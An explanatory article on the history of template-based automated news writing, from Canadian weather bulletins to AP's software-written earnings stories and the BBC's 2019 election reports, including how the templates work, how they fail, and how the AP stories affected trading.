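# Template-based automated news writing before large language models, and what it predicts about generative AI

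## What was template-based news writing, and where did it come from?

Template-based news writing uses software to produce news stories by filling in and combining prewritten text according to fixed rules. An editor or programmer writes the sentences once and leaves blanks in them. When new figures arrive, the software inserts them and produces a readable story seconds later. During the 2010s, news agencies, newspapers and websites used the method to report company earnings, ball games, earthquakes and many other subjects that their staff had either written up by hand or never covered.

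The method needs structured data, meaning information held in fixed fields, so that a program can find each item by its place. Baseball box scores and tables of quarterly profits are structured data, but a recording of a press conference is not. Filling templates is one of the simplest forms of natural-language generation (NLG), the branch of computing that turns data into readable text. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review compares the method to Mad Libs, the party game in which players supply the missing words of a story.

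A real case shows how little is involved. Early on 17 March 2014 an earthquake shook Los Angeles, and the U.S. Geological Survey, the government agency that monitors earthquakes, sent out an automatic notice. Its fields gave a magnitude of 4.7, a depth of eight kilometres, a time of 6:25 a.m. and the distances to nearby towns. At the *Los Angeles Times* a program called Quakebot held a sentence with blanks for most of these:

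> A DEPTH magnitude NUMBER earthquake was reported DAY TIME-OF-DAY …

The finished story, which Slate (2014) reprinted, began, "A shallow magnitude 4.7 earthquake was reported Monday morning five miles from Westwood". Quakebot did little more than copy the magnitude, convert a depth of eight kilometres to "shallow" using the agency's own scale, and convert the timestamp to "Monday morning". The paper's later reports put the magnitude at 4.4, but Quakebot had only the first notice.

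Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind the chatbot ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text, and it writes by predicting the next words rather than by filling in a stored sentence. It can therefore work from a press conference as well as from a table of data, but it can also produce figures that were not in its source material. Generative AI refers to systems built on LLMs and similar models, which create new text, images or sound.

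### From weather bulletins to the Associated Press

Weather forecasters had this technology before journalists did. In *Synthesizing Weather Forecasts from Formatted Data*, Kittredge, Polguère and Goldberg (1986) described a program that composed marine forecasts directly from weather data, and thought the approach feasible where texts have a stereotyped structure. This work led to FoG (Forecast Generator), which the Canadian weather service began using regularly in 1991–92. By 1994 FoG was producing 40% of Canada's operational marine forecasts, in English and French, according to Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues (1994) in *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System*. Its designers had studied more than 100,000 words of old forecasts and planned to vary the phrasing, as a human writer would. They dropped the plan because individual forecasters each had a preferred wording and found it hard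 to accept that two versions could be equally good.

FoG fell out of use in 1995. Reiter (2022), in *FoG*, says this was largely because the weather service's staff could not modify the system and had to take every change to CoGenTex, the firm that made it. Ehud Reiter worked for CoGenTex at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he was writing on the blog of Arria, an NLG vendor where he was chief scientist and which advertises software that customers can configure themselves. Still, his explanation fits a 1994 complaint by FoG's designers about constant change requests from forecasting offices whose language kept drifting.

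Automated writing moved from bulletins to news in 2006, when Thomson Financial, a business information service, began generating stories about company earnings. Each could take as little as 0.3 seconds, according to Techdirt's *Taking The Journalists Out Of Journalism* (2006). In Marketplace's *Robots didn't write this news story* (2006), Thomson manager Andrew Meagher read out a sample, which said analysts expected American Express to earn between 68 and 79 cents a share in the third quarter, with an average estimate of 75 cents. The stories went to Thomson's clients, such as investment managers, and would probably never reach a local newspaper. Meagher told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that when a company reported an abnormal item, Thomson held the story until someone had talked to an analyst. Reuters, then a separate company, was more cautious and used computers mostly to scan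 announcements for set phrases.

Template-based writing next spread to sport. Robbie Allen, an engineer at the networking company Cisco, founded StatSheet in 2007 as a sports statistics site. Its automated stories began in November 2010, although histories of automated news often start the company's story in 2007. They appeared on a new network of 345 websites, one for each team in the top division of American men's college basketball, according to eSchool News' *When the software is the sportswriter* (2010), which relayed a *New York Times* report. The software used template sentences and a stock of about 5,000 phrases, according to Marketplace (2010). It did no linguistic analysis. In 2011 the company changed its name to Automated Insights to mark its move beyond sport, and later sold its software under the name Wordsmith.

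Its main American competitor, Narrative Science, grew out of a university class. In spring 2009, journalism and computer science students at Northwestern University, near Chicago, built StatsMonkey, a program that turned a baseball game's box score and play-by-play record into a report. Rich Gordon, one of four professors who led the class, described the program that autumn in *Machine-Generated News a Threat to Journalists?* (Gordon, 2009). It measured how much each play had changed a team's chance of winning, used the biggest swings to choose a type of story, such as a comeback or a pitchers' duel, and then filled that story in. Its reports ran under the byline "The Machine". Two of the other professors, Kris Hammond and Larry Birnbaum, founded Narrative Science in 2010 to sell the idea, and Stuart Frankel, a former advertising executive, ran the company. It licensed the software from Northwestern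 (McCormick School of Engineering, *McCormick Start-Up Featured in BusinessWeek*).

In 2012 Forbes.com began publishing automated previews of company earnings with Narrative Science's software. A year later the investigative outlet ProPublica used the same product to write descriptions of more than 52,000 American schools, which no newsroom would have had the staff to do by hand. The Tow Center's *The State of Automated Journalism in Newsrooms* lists both cases. At the *Los Angeles Times*, the journalist and programmer Ken Schwencke built Quakebot, modelled on an earlier program that reported homicides. Quakebot was a little over two years old when the Westwood earthquake made it famous in March 2014.

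The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, brought the subject to wide public attention in June 2014, when it announced that software would start producing stories on US corporate earnings in July and would eventually produce most of them. According to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, the agency's own account, Zacks Investment Research supplied the data, Automated Insights supplied the software, and AP worked out the structure of the stories with Automated Insights. AP had already spent several years automatically formatting much of its sports agate, the small-type columns of scores and tables, straight from a supplier's data. The earnings reports were different because they were in prose.

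OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone in a newsroom could then get fluent text on nearly any subject without writing a template or paying for a data feed, the stream of structured data the older software needed.

### Sellers, wire services and in-house builders

A vendor's count of automated stories may consist largely of texts that no newspaper reader ever saw, because natural language generation (NLG) firms such as Automated Insights and Narrative Science sold software to all kinds of businesses, not just news publishers. In 2012 Narrative Science had about 30 clients, most of which used its product for internal memos, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Is the Future of Journalism Computerized?*. The few published examples were a small section of Forbes.com, game recaps for the sports broadcaster Big Ten Network, and housing articles for the trade publisher Hanley Wood, which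 reportedly paid around $10 for each 500-word piece.

Wire services such as AP send their stories to many outlets. Dozens of customers may print an automated AP earnings report, or none may, so the number of reports AP issues doesn't show how widely they were published. Newsrooms that built their own tools, like the *Los Angeles Times* with Quakebot and the *Washington Post* with Heliograf, mostly published the results themselves, so their counts are closer to the number of stories readers could find.

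These groups overlapped. Thomson Financial built its own software and sold its own stories. AP bought from Automated Insights and also invested in the firm's latest financing round, so neither is an independent judge of the other's work. Most of the early numbers on automated news come from companies like these, which had something to sell or a decision to defend. The numbers may be accurate, but outsiders have checked few of them.

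### Why finance, sport and weather came first

A template costs about the same to write whether it produces one story or ten thousand, so it pays only where similar events keep happening. Allen made this point about college basketball, estimating that the big sports media ignored at least 200 top-division schools. Once his algorithm existed, StatSheet could cover small schools like Lamar and Elon as well as Duke and North Carolina at no extra cost. Companies' quarterly earnings and daily changes in the weather also provide regular material for templates.

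Template-based writing also needs facts that are already in fixed fields. In these subjects, people had recorded them that way for reasons unrelated to journalism. Baseball scorers, for example, record every play whether or not a reporter attends. Automation stalled where such data was missing. *News produced by algorithms* (2016), from the Finnish media group Alma Media, reports that the business paper *Kauppalehti* could not really automate its earnings coverage even if it wanted to, because Finland and the rest of the European Union had not yet settled how to standardise financial data. The Danish financial news service Ritzau Finans had to develop its own workaround. Suitable data did not guarantee automation, however. Finland's sports results met the required standard, but according to the journalism researcher Carl-Gustav Lindén, nobody there had yet used them for automated news.

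The form of the story mattered as much. Techdirt observed of the Thomson project that earnings reports follow a rigid format even when people write them. Meagher described the reporter's version of the job as picking up a press release, checking the comparisons in a database and writing "a fairly vanilla-type story". Journalists had been following much of this formula from memory for decades before programmers automated it.

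Andreas Graefe, a German researcher who surveyed the field in 2016, wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* that automated news was limited to routine, repetitive topics with clean and accurate data. Software that depended on such data could miss important parts of a story. Gordon gives the example of a 2003 playoff game in which a Chicago Cubs fan caught a foul ball that a fielder might otherwise have taken for an out. StatsMonkey would have missed this, the most notorious moment of the night, because neither the box score nor the play-by-play has a field for spectators. For earnings stories, Meagher conceded that the computer could report that profits had fallen, but a reporter still had to find out why.

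### One practice, 157 names

People have called this practice "robot journalism", "automated journalism", "algorithmic journalism" and, more recently, "AI-generated news". Writers often use these names interchangeably, although their meanings differ. In *Generative AI and the New Landscape of Automated Journalism*, Bartleman, Schapals and Dubois (2026) reviewed 185 peer-reviewed English-language studies published between 2012 and 2024 and found 157 distinct but overlapping terms. The most common were "automated journalism", which appeared in 64% of the studies, and "robot journalism", which appeared in 35%. Of the 29 terms containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", 19 appeared in studies from 2024.

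The review found that scholars use different terms for the same thing and similar terms for different things. An encyclopedia entry by Yeung and Dodds (2024), *Automated Journalism*, uses the phrase broadly enough to include the gathering and distribution of news, including the recommendation systems that choose which articles a reader sees. The review itself wrongly dates the rise of generative AI to 2014 and to the *Los Angeles Times*'s earthquake story, which was produced with a template rather than generative AI.

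This ambiguity makes survey and experimental results hard to interpret. An editor who tells a survey that their newspaper uses "automated journalism" may mean that software writes its football reports or that software arranges its home page. A 2017 reader experiment on "AI-written" articles may have used template text, while one from 2024 may have used ChatGPT's, so pooling them mixes reactions to very different prose. The problem is getting worse quickly, since 65 of the 185 studies in the review appeared in 2024 alone.

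An automated story, in the narrow sense useful for history, is one that software assembled from structured data using rules people wrote in advance. This definition excludes recommendation systems, transcription tools, and articles drafted by an LLM.

By the time ChatGPT appeared, news organisations had years of experience with automated stories in this sense. They had learned something about what the software cost, how it failed, whether readers minded and what happened to the people who used to write the stories. A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use as a guide to a new one. Template-based writing is an obvious candidate for generative AI in newsrooms, since it was the last time software took over the writing of finished news stories. Whether it is a good candidate depends on which parts of that experience came from automating news in general and which came from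 using templates.

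## How does the software turn data into a story?

Quakebot needed only one stored sentence and a rule that described a depth of eight kilometres as "shallow". A story about a company's quarterly earnings takes more work, because the same figures can support several stories and someone has to choose among them before the figures exist.

*Automated Content Production* (Diakopoulos, 2019) describes three stages that many rule-based natural-language generation systems follow. In document planning, the program selects the facts to include and puts them in order. In microplanning, it picks sentences and words. In realisation, it applies grammar, so that verbs agree with their subjects and nouns take the right plural. In a newsroom, before these stages, someone has to supply and check the data, and the program has to compute facts that follow from the data but aren't stated in it. Afterwards, the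 story goes either straight to publication or to an editor.

### One earnings story from start to finish

On 30 October 2014 Inventure Foods, a Phoenix company that made potato chips and sold frozen berries, published its third-quarter results. The same morning AP issued a story assembled by Wordsmith, with the headline "Inventure Foods misses Street 3Q forecasts" ("Street" being Wall Street). In nine short sentences, the story reported net income of $3.1 million, or 15 cents a share, and earnings of 11 cents a share after adjusting for one-off gains. It then stated that the results had not met expectations and that analysts had expected 13 cents on average. Revenue was $72.6 million, against an expected $73.6 million. The share price had risen 2% since January and 19% over twelve months. A note at the bottom credited Automated Insights and Zacks.

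The process started with the company's own announcement. Inventure Foods (2014) reported earnings of 15 cents a share, or 11 cents adjusted, on revenue up 33.1% to $72.6 million. Wordsmith used a data feed instead of the announcement itself. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, analysts at Zacks built the feed by going through press releases, regulatory filings and stock prices for the numbers AP had asked for. People still did the reading, but earlier in the process and at another firm. A program can easily check that no field is blank, but whether a field held the right number depended mostly on Zacks, and AP spent months verifying the quality of the data.

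The feed held results and estimates but had no field for a "miss", so the program had to work that out by subtraction. Revenue was $1 million, or 1.4%, below what analysts expected. Analysts also expected earnings of 13 cents per share. Inventure missed that estimate by 2 cents, about 15%, on adjusted earnings of 11 cents, but beat it by the same amount on unadjusted earnings of 15 cents. The word "misses" therefore depends on a rule telling the program to use the adjusted figure. The rule is sensible because analysts' estimates usually leave out one-off items, but someone who knew earnings coverage had to write it.

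Other comparisons were possible. Just Food (2014), a trade news site, reported the same results a day later and gave the analysts' forecast as 12 cents, which reduces the miss to 1 cent. Its report opened with nine months of rising sales and profits, then covered the 3% fall in Inventure's shares that day and quoted an analyst who still liked the company. AP's story mentioned neither the day's trading nor the previous year. Inventure Foods' *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2014), a regulatory filing published days later, shows how much a comparison with 2013 would have changed the story.

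| What the program could compare | Result | Headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings (11 cents) with Zacks's estimate (13 cents) | 15% below | Misses forecasts |
| Unadjusted earnings (15 cents) with Zacks's estimate (13 cents) | 15% above | Beats forecasts |
| Adjusted earnings (11 cents) with the estimate in Just Food (12 cents) | 8% below | Misses forecasts |
| Revenue ($72.6 million) with Zacks's estimate ($73.6 million) | 1.4% below | Misses forecasts |
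| Revenue ($72.6 million) with a year earlier ($54.5 million) | 33% above | Sales jump |
| Net income ($3.1 million) with a year earlier ($2.1 million) | 44% above | Profit jumps |

Journalists call choosing a storyline "finding the angle". Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor at AP, worked with colleagues to settle on a handful of storylines, which developers at Automated Insights turned into code. She told Nieman Reports that however many variables you think of, "you might not think of every variable". Kris Hammond of Narrative Science told Wright (2015), in *Algorithmic Authors*, that in sport a blow-out needs a different story from a "squeaker". ProPublica's editors had to pick an angle for each of their 52,000 school descriptions, which compared one school with another. They compared only schools in the same district or state, because economic and policy conditions differ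 too much across longer distances.

Once the angle is fixed, the program orders the facts and picks the words. Some of the wording depends on earlier sentences. AP's story described Inventure's revenue as "also missing" forecasts, which is correct only if earnings missed too. The story used "climbed" for one rise in the share price and "increased" for the other. Diakopoulos describes rules that block a verb the text has already used.

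The software applies house style last, and AP enforced it strictly. In *The cultural capital you need to work with automated news*, by Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia (2024), an AP executive describes master lists of what to call every company on first and second mention, stored as columns of data for the template. A later mention of Inventure calls it "the snack maker", a label that presumably also came from a stored list, although 64% of the company's revenue that quarter came from frozen food.

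The news organization then publishes the finished story, with or without human review. AP's editors read every draft during the system's first quarter, and after that most stories went onto the wire without review.

### The rules written out

The pseudocode below is a reconstruction from the published story. It is not the code that AP or Automated Insights used.

```
RECONSTRUCTION

CHECK
  if any required number is blank: alert an editor and stop

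COMPUTE
  if there is an adjusted figure:  eps = adjusted_eps     (11 cents)
  otherwise:                       eps = reported_eps     (15 cents)
  eps_gap = (eps - eps_estimate) / eps_estimate           (-15%)
  rev_gap = (revenue - rev_estimate) / rev_estimate       (-1.4%)

CHOOSE THE ANGLE
  if both gaps are negative:  "COMPANY misses Street QUARTER forecasts"
  if both gaps are positive:  "COMPANY beats Street QUARTER forecasts"
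  otherwise:                  headline for a mixed result

WRITE, IN THIS ORDER
  net income:     "reported net income of" or "reported a loss of"
  per share:      reported_eps
  adjustment:     if adjusted_eps < reported_eps: "non-recurring gains"
                  if adjusted_eps > reported_eps: "non-recurring costs"
  verdict:        if eps_gap < 0: "did not meet" expectations
  revenue:        if rev_gap < 0 and eps_gap < 0: "also missing"
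                  if rev_gap < 0 and eps_gap >= 0: "missing"
  share price:    change since January, change over 12 months

FINISH
  apply company names and house style; add credit line; publish
```

The branches that Inventure's figures triggered can be inferred from the story. The others, such as the wording for a loss or a mixed result, are guesses at what a template like this would need.

The software chose the phrase "non-recurring gains" for the adjustment line because one number was smaller than another. The Inventure Foods filing points to a probable source for at least part of those gains. Inventure had bought a frozen-vegetable business, Fresh Frozen Foods, in November 2013 and had promised an extra payment if the business hit certain targets. During 2014 it decided that the business would probably fall short and cut the expected payment to zero. That reduction counted as income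 in the accounts, and revaluations of this kind came to $2.65 million over nine months. Some of Inventure's profit therefore probably came from an acquisition doing worse than hoped. A reporter with time to look might have found this a better story than the one about forecasts, but the software would have needed a field for it in the data feed and a rule for using that field.

### How large is a large gap?

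The reconstruction only tests whether a gap is above or below zero, but AP's real rules also depended on the gap's size. A business reporter can sense from knowledge of the industry when a company's results are far from expectations. For Wordsmith, AP had to set exact ranges for what counted as a large or small difference, according to Nieman Reports. Those ranges affected the story's wording and structure, including whether a miss belonged in the headline.

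The unit used to measure an earnings miss also matters. Diakopoulos gives an example of the one-line automated alerts on financial terminals, in which IBM earns $3.02 a share against an expected $3.14. That miss of 12 cents is six times Inventure's 2 cents, but as a percentage it is under 4%, about a quarter of Inventure's 15%. A rule in cents and a rule in percentages would rank the two companies in opposite order, so a newsroom has to pick one, or some mixture, and apply it to thousands of stories.

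Other newsrooms had the same difficulty with other subjects. At the *Los Angeles Times*, the city editor simply declared that Quakebot should cover every earthquake of magnitude 3.0 or more in the Los Angeles area, and some critics think it writes too many stories about small ones. The Norwegian news agency NTB had to decide how well a small party must do before an election story names it instead of counting it under "others". An editor there told Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia that these decisions were sometimes quite hard.

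An automated report can mislead through its wording even when its data are correct. LabSense, the firm that automated football reports for the Belgian newspaper group Sudpresse, proposed saying that a team that lost 5–0 had been "crushed". Sudpresse refused because, under Belgian football rules, a 5–0 score can also mean that one side forfeited, so the word might have described a match that was never played. The newspaper group chose to keep its reports "cold" and neutral. James Kotecki of Automated Insights told Wright that changing or moving a single word can create an unintended factual error.

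### The BBC's election night

The BBC used this approach under time pressure in the British general election of December 2019. BBC News Labs' *General election 2019* (2019) describes how the broadcaster's innovation team connected its results feed to Arria, the vendor that employed Ehud Reiter, and built a template for each constituency's result, with different structures for a party holding, losing or gaining the seat. When a result came in, the system generated a draft and posted an alert in the messaging app Slack, and a journalist in Belfast, Cardiff, Glasgow or London checked and published it. The teams published 649 stories in English, covering every constituency except St Ives, which had not yet declared, and 40 in Welsh, for which they had written a separate template. The total was about 100,000 words in ten hours.

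BBC News' *General Election 2019* (2019) reprinted the story for Vauxhall, in south London, and most of its sentences are easy to trace to the data. Labour "holds the seat with a decreased majority" because it also won in 2017 and its majority fell from 20,250 votes to 19,612. Three candidates lost their £500 deposits because each received less than 5% of the vote. The remark that this was the first December general election since 1923 was true everywhere, so a journalist could write it once for all 650 seats. The story mentioned Kate Hoey, the previous MP, only to give the size of her majority. It did not explain why Vauxhall had a new MP, since a table of votes doesn't include the reason.

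BBC journalists could prepare all this because an election has a finite set of outcomes. One of them told Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia that nobody knows in advance who will win a seat, "but you know all the possibilities in advance". These included a dead heat, a gain or a loss, the change in the majority, the order of the losing candidates and their deposits, and six or seven basic sentences covered them. Senior editors still needed convincing. Conor Molumby of News Labs recalls in *Publishing semi-automated content at the BBC* (Molumby, 2020) that several versions had to pass through many levels of approval. Editors were most reassured when they read sample stories for different scenarios and saw the template produce correct stories from old election data.

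Much of the BBC's editorial policy is in its style guides, but some is only in people's heads, and the hardest part was putting that into words. A manager said that a win by 50 votes might be "very narrow" and a win by 50% of the votes enormous, and that someone had to work out the cutoffs between such descriptions. The cutoffs were still imperfect on election night, when some headlines announced a win with over 50% of the vote although the winner had over 75%. This was true, but a technologist checking the drafts corrected it because the BBC is often accused of bias, and understating a party's victory could look biased.

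In a few significant seats, such as Kensington, journalists added context by hand. A BBC research paper (2021) warned journalists handling edge cases not to add so much detail that they fall behind schedule.

### A skill some journalists could not acquire

Whoever writes a template has to write every version of the story in advance. Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia held 30 interviews between June 2020 and April 2021 to find out what this demands of journalists. They spoke to editors, executives and technologists at 23 news organisations in Europe, North America and Australia. Eight of the interviews were at the BBC, where one of the two researchers had a secondment.

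People at different organisations described the same procedure. They imagined an ideal story, as a good reporter would write it, and then broke it into parts that could recur. An AP executive, who called this working backwards, explained that earnings can rise, fall or stay flat, and that each possibility needs its own branch. Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian broadcaster, began with a perfect basketball report and then tested how much of it a template could reproduce. The *Washington Post* worked with a Northwestern University researcher who interviewed journalists and built several prototypes to pin down what they considered newsworthy in an election. A *Post* executive said that defining newsworthiness was harder than the programming.

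Some journalists found this way of writing difficult. According to a senior technologist, some people at BBC training sessions saw at once that a whole branch of a story might exist only under certain conditions, while others "couldn't reason what that story would be" once blocks of text could combine in different ways. An editor at the German newspaper *Stuttgarter Zeitung* saw three or four colleagues get lost within the first hour or two of a software vendor's workshop. A BBC manager attributed the difficulty to some journalists thinking about the particular story in front of them and not the pattern it belongs to. That is understandable, because reporters are trained mostly to look for what makes today's event different from yesterday's.

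The evidence for this is fairly thin. The researchers sought out people who worked with automated news, so the accounts of those who struggled come from colleagues who did not. The BBC technologist also described the strugglers as "reluctant", which does not mean they were unable, and a single workshop is a poor test of either. Still, several organisations believed it enough to change how they hired. The BBC gave journalists a small test of abstract thinking before they joined News Labs. RADAR, a British service that writes local stories from public data, recruited people much more comfortable with numbers than the average journalist. NTB tried teaching its journalists to write template code and concluded that it was easier to teach journalism to a programmer, although one of its executives guessed that 80% of programmers would never understand journalism.

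### What follows from the design

A template can produce only the statements that someone wrote into it. The BBC's system generated election stories without quotations or analysis, which Robert McKenzie, the editor of News Labs, told BBC News was "quite a big downside" for the quality of the journalism. For an automated story on British high streets, a BBC journalist partly solved the lack of quotations by asking a business representative for two comments in advance, one for places with above-average retail activity and one for places below average. The template inserted whichever fitted. A colleague was uneasy about attributing a quotation to someone who had only responded hypothetically. The journalist thought it acceptable if the speaker understood the arrangement and the template never put the words in the wrong context. Both views are reasonable, but a reader who sees the quotation in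 a story about their own town will surely assume that the speaker had that town in mind.

Because people write all the text and rules, an editor can trace any word in the output back to a field or a rule, which is not possible with an LLM. If "misses" looks wrong, the editor only has to check the adjusted earnings, the estimate and the rule that compares them. Molumby found that BBC editors, who were accustomed to asking reporters how they had reached a conclusion, had to get used to checking the source data instead. Most of the first drafts that ProPublica received had errors, usually data in the wrong part of the text. Its editors marked them up and the developers changed the code, which fixed the problem in every other description that used the same rule. A bad rule also causes errors everywhere it applies.

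Someone has to write a new template for each type of story, because an earnings template is no help with football. The BBC's Welsh stories needed their own template even though the data and the possible outcomes were the same. Diakopoulos reports that four writers at RADAR could write fifteen templates a week, each of which could generate about 250 local versions. That is a little over a day's work per template for a specialist who does nothing else.

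Unforeseen cases are the hardest to handle because the program does not stop when one comes up. It finds the branch whose condition is true and prints the ordinary sentence. In Switzerland, some referendum proposals need a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's regions, and the two nearly always agree. A journalist at the publisher Tamedia told Danzon-Chambaud and Cornia that it would have been easy to forget the exception and publish a story that a proposal had passed with 52% of the vote when the cantons had rejected it. The *Washington Post* needed a lot of help from its political staff to list unusual cases such as runoffs and races with no winner on the night.

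This works better when the data already exist. For a BBC story about tree planting, with 300 local versions, the journalist had the whole dataset and could look at its extremes while writing the template. For earnings, matches and elections, journalists have to write the template before the event. If a stadium roof collapsed during a football match, a template could still produce a report of the goals that didn't mention the collapse. NTB worried about such cases at length and decided not to publish an automated story when anything about a match was exceptional, although someone still has to define "exceptional" or notice it.

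Automatic alarms help with some of this. In 2015 Wordsmith had no warning for improbable figures, even a 71% fall in a large company's share price. By the time Diakopoulos was writing, AP had checks that alerted an editor to wild anomalies, such as a 90% fall. But an alarm is another threshold, so it misses errors that look plausible. If Zacks had sent 15 cents in the field for Inventure's adjusted earnings, no sensible alarm would have gone off, and the headline would have been wrong.

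## What did automated earnings stories change at the Associated Press and in the markets?

Until 2014, AP's reporters wrote up the quarterly results of about 300 companies by hand. They did their own calculations, and one compared the job to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis", according to the trade-press article *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor for business news, began testing software for the task in December 2012. "What I'm trying to get out of is the data processing business," he said, according to Beaujon's *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*.

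AP took about a year and a half to develop automated earnings stories it was willing to send to customers. The first stories from Automated Insights' program Wordsmith, using figures from Zacks Investment Research, appeared in mid-July 2014. Five reporters compared drafts with the companies' press releases, checked the spelling and arithmetic, and reported bugs to Automated Insights to fix. In October 2014, after one quarter of these checks, AP began sending most of the stories directly to the wire.

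### From 300 stories a quarter to more than 4,000

When AP announced the project in June 2014, it said it could supply up to 4,400 stories a quarter. Quarterly output had passed 3,000 by January 2015, according to White's update on AP's blog, *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Later that year, Ferrara put it at 3,700 and Nieman Reports at about 3,500. By late 2015 it was more than 4,000, according to Nieman Lab (2016). AP had come close to its target about a year after most stories stopped passing through an editor.

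Later counts differ. AP's Francesco Marconi told the trade publication AdExchanger that output was close to 4,000 a quarter, while the vendor, Automated Insights, puts it at around 4,500 companies. The highest number, nearly 5,000, comes from IR Magazine's *Automated earnings coverage leads to trading volume increase, says report* (January 2017). ETCentric's *AI-Powered Tools Assist Human Reporting at News Outlets*, a digest of 2019 press coverage, gives 3,700, which may just repeat the figure Ferrara gave in 2015. AP puts the starting point at 300, and the researchers who later studied the rollout put it at 400. Output grew about tenfold or more on any of these numbers, but they all seem to come from AP, its vendor or people who worked with AP.

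Most of the growth came from small companies. AP's customers are largely local outlets, and Philana Patterson, the editor who oversaw the rollout, told Nieman Reports that AP had stopped covering companies that interested them during the cutbacks of the 2000s. By autumn 2015 AP was adding public companies with a market value above $75 million, along with some Canadian and European ones. Ferrara wanted the added coverage to help keep customers that had been losing staff, and did not expect local markets to pay more for it. Newspapers and online outlets still brought in 34% of AP's revenue in 2014.

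Newspapers could also build on the automated stories. The *Battle Creek Enquirer* in Michigan, where the cereal maker Kellogg is one of the largest employers, based its own coverage on AP's earnings reports and had local reporters add what mattered to the town. AP would probably have covered a company as large as Kellogg anyway. For a $100 million company in a town whose paper had no business reporter, the AP story may have been the only coverage.

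### The companies that still got a reporter

In January 2015, AP reporters still added to the stories on 120 companies, including Apple, Google and Coca-Cola, by updating the automated version or writing a separate piece, according to The Verge's *AP’s ‘robot journalists’ are writing their own stories now*. Editors monitored another 180 companies in case a follow-up was worthwhile. Ten more, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, got no automated story because their results needed more careful handling. AP revised the lists every quarter. By that autumn, according to Nieman Reports, 80 companies always got extra reporting, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220 and sometimes added to them.

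Both splits add up to 300, the number of companies AP covered before it had the software. AP's journalists therefore kept watching about as many companies as before, while several thousand others were covered only by the template. If the two outlets counted the same way, the number of companies guaranteed a reporter's attention also fell by a third within a year.

For the largest companies, software took over the first version of the earnings story from reporters. When Apple announced record results in January 2015, AP published an automated story within minutes, headlined "Apple tops Street 1Q forecasts". AP reporter Brandon Bailey could then work on a longer article that put the numbers in context and quoted Apple's executives. This is close to what AP had promised in June 2014, when it said reporters would write about what the numbers meant. AP also said automation had freed a fifth of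 its business staff's time.

Researchers who studied the rollout found that 23 companies in their sample did not get automated stories until the last quarter of 2015, although several were larger than companies AP had already added. Eighteen of the 23 were in mining, electric utilities or banking, and the researchers thought AP had probably been waiting for rules that suited those industries.

### The same template in 2025

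AP still publishes these stories. Associated Press' *Thomson Reuters* (2025), from November, reports third-quarter earnings of $423 million and adjusted earnings of 85 cents a share, compared with the 81 cents analysts expected. Thomson Reuters is a descendant of Thomson Financial, which was automating earnings stories in 2006. Associated Press' *Caterpillar* (2025), from the week before, has nearly the same sentences in the same order. Both stories end with a note crediting Automated Insights and Zacks.

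The 2025 stories follow the 2014 Inventure Foods story almost line for line, with small differences. They now give the number of analysts behind each estimate, and Caterpillar's names restructuring costs as the item it adjusts for, where Inventure's had only "non-recurring gains". The headlines have changed more. Inventure's said the company had missed forecasts, while both 2025 stories are headed "Q3 Earnings Snapshot". This wording is duller, but it means the template doesn't need a rule for deciding whether a miss is big enough for a headline.

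AP is stricter about newer kinds of AI. In News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*, Troy Thibodeaux, AP's director of products and services, recalled that members and customers demanded "nothing that AI has touched" in their feeds when AP began working with LLMs. AP's standards team responded with a rule that a journalist must review any such content before customers get it. Associated Press' *AP leading with AI* lists English-to-Spanish translation checked by a person and trials of suggested headlines and summaries, but doesn't mention the earnings stories.

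So customers who refused generative AI had for years been taking thousands of template stories a quarter, most of which no editor had read. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a template can't invent a sentence, though it can print a wrong number. Many customers had also probably never thought of the earnings stories as AI.

### What the stories did to trading

In 2014 Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, accounting researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, realised that AP's plan could answer the old question of whether news coverage itself makes people trade. This is hard to test because journalists write about a company when something has happened to it, so a rise in trading could come from the article or the event.

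AP's rollout avoided much of this problem, as Simmons (2017) explains in an account for Stanford's business school. AP extended its coverage because software made it cheap, not because the companies had become more newsworthy. The articles also contained no new information, since they came out a few hours after each company's press release and used only public sources. If trading rose when a company began to get automated stories, the likely cause was that AP had put public facts into readable form and distributed them.

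The published paper followed 2,268 companies from early 2012 to late 2015, according to Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*. Their median market value was $250 million, small for a listed company. AP added companies in five batches, one each quarter from the end of 2014, and mostly started with the larger ones. About a third of the sample got no automated stories during the study. The staggered rollout created a natural experiment, in which the researchers could compare groups of companies they had not assigned themselves.

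The researchers' method was difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is this subtraction:

```
effect =   (trading after - trading before), companies with automated stories
         - (trading after - trading before), companies without them
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trading around earnings announcements rose by 16% at companies that had started to get stories and by 5% over the same months at companies that had not. Trading at the first group would probably have risen by 5% anyway, for instance because the stock market was busier, so the estimated effect of the stories is the remaining 11 percentage points. AP added companies in batches, so a company could be in the comparison group in early 2015 and in the covered group that summer. A one-off event in a single quarter is therefore unlikely to explain the result, because it would have had to affect each batch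 just as that batch started to get stories.

Abnormal trading volume, meaning trading compared with what is usual for that stock, rose by about 11% on average in the two days or so after an earnings announcement. Market depth, the number of shares an investor can buy or sell without moving the price, also increased at the companies with automated stories. In a shallow market, an investor selling a large holding in a small company pushes down the price they receive. The researchers saw no sign that prices became more volatile.

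The stories neither sped up nor slowed down price discovery, the process by which a share price comes to reflect new information. According to DeHaan, this is because professional investors have the numbers "within seconds" of their release, so the large price movements are over before AP's story appears.

The researchers concluded that retail investors, people investing their own money, were the most likely source of the increase in trading. They could not see who read the stories, but they used trade prices to make a reasonable guess at who placed the orders. American brokers often send small investors' orders to firms off the main exchanges, which fill them at a price better by a fraction of a cent. Large institutions usually trade at a whole or half cent, so trades at odd fractions of a cent are a rough marker for retail investors. The marker misses some retail orders, including many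 of those that wait for a set price, so it probably understates their part in the increase.

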